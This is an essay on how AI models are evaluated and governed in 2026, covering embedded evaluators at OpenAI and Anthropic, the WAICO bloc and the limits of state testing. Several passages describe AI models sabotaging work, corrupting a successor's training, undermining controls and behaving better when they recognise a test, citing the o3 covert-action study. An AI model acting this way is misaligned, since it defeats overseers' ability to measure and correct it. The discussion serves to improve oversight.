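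OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will study models during training.

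This is less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026) sensibly concludes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the partners are credible and the work is valuable, but that the arrangement does not meet the pledge.

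Both companies choose their evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company they review. Yet Anthropic also chose Accenture, which it pays for the work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

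Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. According to a repost of CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason, a dismissal like this could make other engineers more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

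Embedded evaluators already have some of the access that the EU's July regulation lets official testers demand. But a company can end a pilot, while a developer that refuses the Commission risks a fine. The trend in the United States in late 2026 is therefore towards self-assessment with private checking rather than state testing.

### Different subjects and rival organisations

Two governments that both test models may be looking for different things. The American security agencies' classified test covers hacking, while Chinese officials mainly check for forbidden content. In the World Internet Conference's 24-country assessment, most governments had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at evaluating models and verifying companies' claims. A new institute is therefore poor evidence of convergence until it has tested models.

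Governments also keep many of the results to themselves. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold dangerous material, such as questions about biological weapons. That danger justifies some secrecy, but not hiding whether a model passed. If the American and Chinese governments never exchange results, neither can know whether the other would have stopped the same model.

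The countries have also joined rival organisations. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Eight more soon joined, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but no G7 or EU country, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Kenya is the only country in both WAICO and the testing network. In November, China became the first country to ratify the agreement (Brasil de Fato, *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial*, 2026), and Russia's government accepted it soon afterwards, according to the Russian news site Vesti.

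WAICO's three priorities are helping developing countries use AI, matching suppliers with customers, and supporting the United Nations. Its founders also mention reducing risks, but the priorities include no testing body or common safety test, so WAICO is not yet a rival system of testing. Most members have little AI expertise, so they might later adopt Chinese standards along with Chinese models. If those standards resembled today's filing tests, dozens of countries could be checking models for content while paying little attention to pathogens or loss of control.

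The membership may also change. China has invited the European Commission to join, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo, which cited a Brussels publication's unnamed sources. The EU had already joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains.

### Why the arrangements look alike

One explanation is the "Brussels effect", Bradford's name for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. A company that must meet a strict European rule may find it cheaper to follow that rule everywhere, so the rule can spread even if no foreign government copies it. A comparison from the University of Turku treats this effect as already happening in AI but does not test whether it is.

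The dates mostly contradict the idea that the similarities come from copying the EU. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks by May 2024, more than a year before the EU's Code. Copying does explain the similarities among American states, such as their identical definition of a critical incident. South Korea's compute threshold also matches the American figure rather than the European one.

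Bradford's point about costs is more convincing. A developer that has tested whether a model can help make a pathogen has no reason to repeat the test for each country. It can write up the same results for several governments, as Anthropic did when it published a separate compliance framework for California alongside its voluntary policy. But this cannot explain why the Chinese developers offer their models in Europe without publishing a policy.

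The documents use similar ideas partly because some of the same experts worked on them. Bengio helped lead both the European Code and the Singapore research agenda. Staff of SaferAI, which has pressed the EU to enforce its Act, contributed to the World Internet Conference's report alongside employees of Alibaba and Huawei. In September 2024, Xue Lan and other prominent Chinese experts joined foreign colleagues in calling for governments to prepare for AI emergencies. Experts can spread a vocabulary this way, but they have not persuaded China to require thresholds for catastrophic risk.

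Developers' access to their own models best explains why self-assessment is so common. China designed its filing procedure to control speech and had little reason to imitate a Californian company's safety policy, yet it still made developers test first. Britain also relies on developers, although it has some of the best state testers in the world. If a lack of skill were the only obstacle to state testing, Britain should by now have moved much of the work to the state. But AISI can test a model only once the company hands it over, while the company's engineers have access throughout training.

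If this explanation is right, self-assessment will last even if governments fall out. The explanation doesn't cover whether they will agree on a power to halt, because that requires a decision by legislators rather than access to a model.

### What state testers can verify

A state tester can prove that a danger exists much more easily than it can rule one out. If AISI finds a way around a model's safeguards, they are weak, whatever the company believes. But a more patient attacker might still succeed even if AISI finds nothing.

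Testers can also check a developer's reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, then published its own assessment, which discussed what Anthropic had removed from the public version. A government body with few staff could do this for many more models than it could test from scratch, but it would miss any danger the company left out of the report.

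Testing the finished model also misses risks that arise inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that a model could do serious harm during internal deployment, for example by corrupting the training of its successor, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model in use. The Hugging Face attack supports both points, since it happened before release and OpenAI's monitoring was slow to identify it. The argument is sound, though Apollo has an interest in it because it sells its evaluation skills and now has a contract to do embedded work.

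France's institute advises evaluators with limited time to first identify which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. When AISI or the American centre runs a test, the developer makes that decision, so even a perfect test may have no effect.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that can detect when it is being tested may behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Suppose a model would sabotage 2% of real tasks, but detects 90% of tests and never sabotages those. Testers would then see sabotage in only 0.2% of their trials, and running more trials would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 2%.

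This problem already complicates safety research. In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, so some of the improvement may have come from the model behaving better when it recognised a test.

State testers are probably worse placed than developers to deal with models that notice they are being tested. They usually work in artificial environments, and the network advises making tasks and tools more realistic so that agents are less likely to notice the test. A developer can also study records of what the model did for its own engineers, when it had less reason to suspect a test. Apollo's work at OpenAI includes looking for sabotage during internal use. Governments that rely on testing a finished model would benefit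 from demanding those records too.

### The same blind spots everywhere

The case for state tests that differ from the developer's also applies between countries. Suppose three institutes each miss 40% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are independent, about 6% of dangerous models will get past all three, but if they run the same test in the same way, 40% will. The network's common guide makes results easier to compare, but it could also lead the institutes to miss the same models.

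Most of the arrangements already share some gaps. Testers usually examine one model or agent at a time, although about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. Few governments see how a company uses a model internally. Frameworks focus on much the same short list of dangers, so they could all miss a catastrophe of a kind nobody listed. The same few private evaluators also work across the industry. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a weakness in its methods could affect the assessment of both companies' models.

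Rivalry could help, because a Chinese institute has good reason to look hard for flaws in an American model, and an American institute has good reason to do the same with Kimi or DeepSeek. Each side will suspect the other of exaggerating for political reasons, as Boeing's defenders could suspect China when it was first to ground the 737 MAX. Publishing the method addresses that suspicion better than relying on trust, because others can repeat the test. The network could therefore standardise how its members report tests while encouraging them to design different ones.
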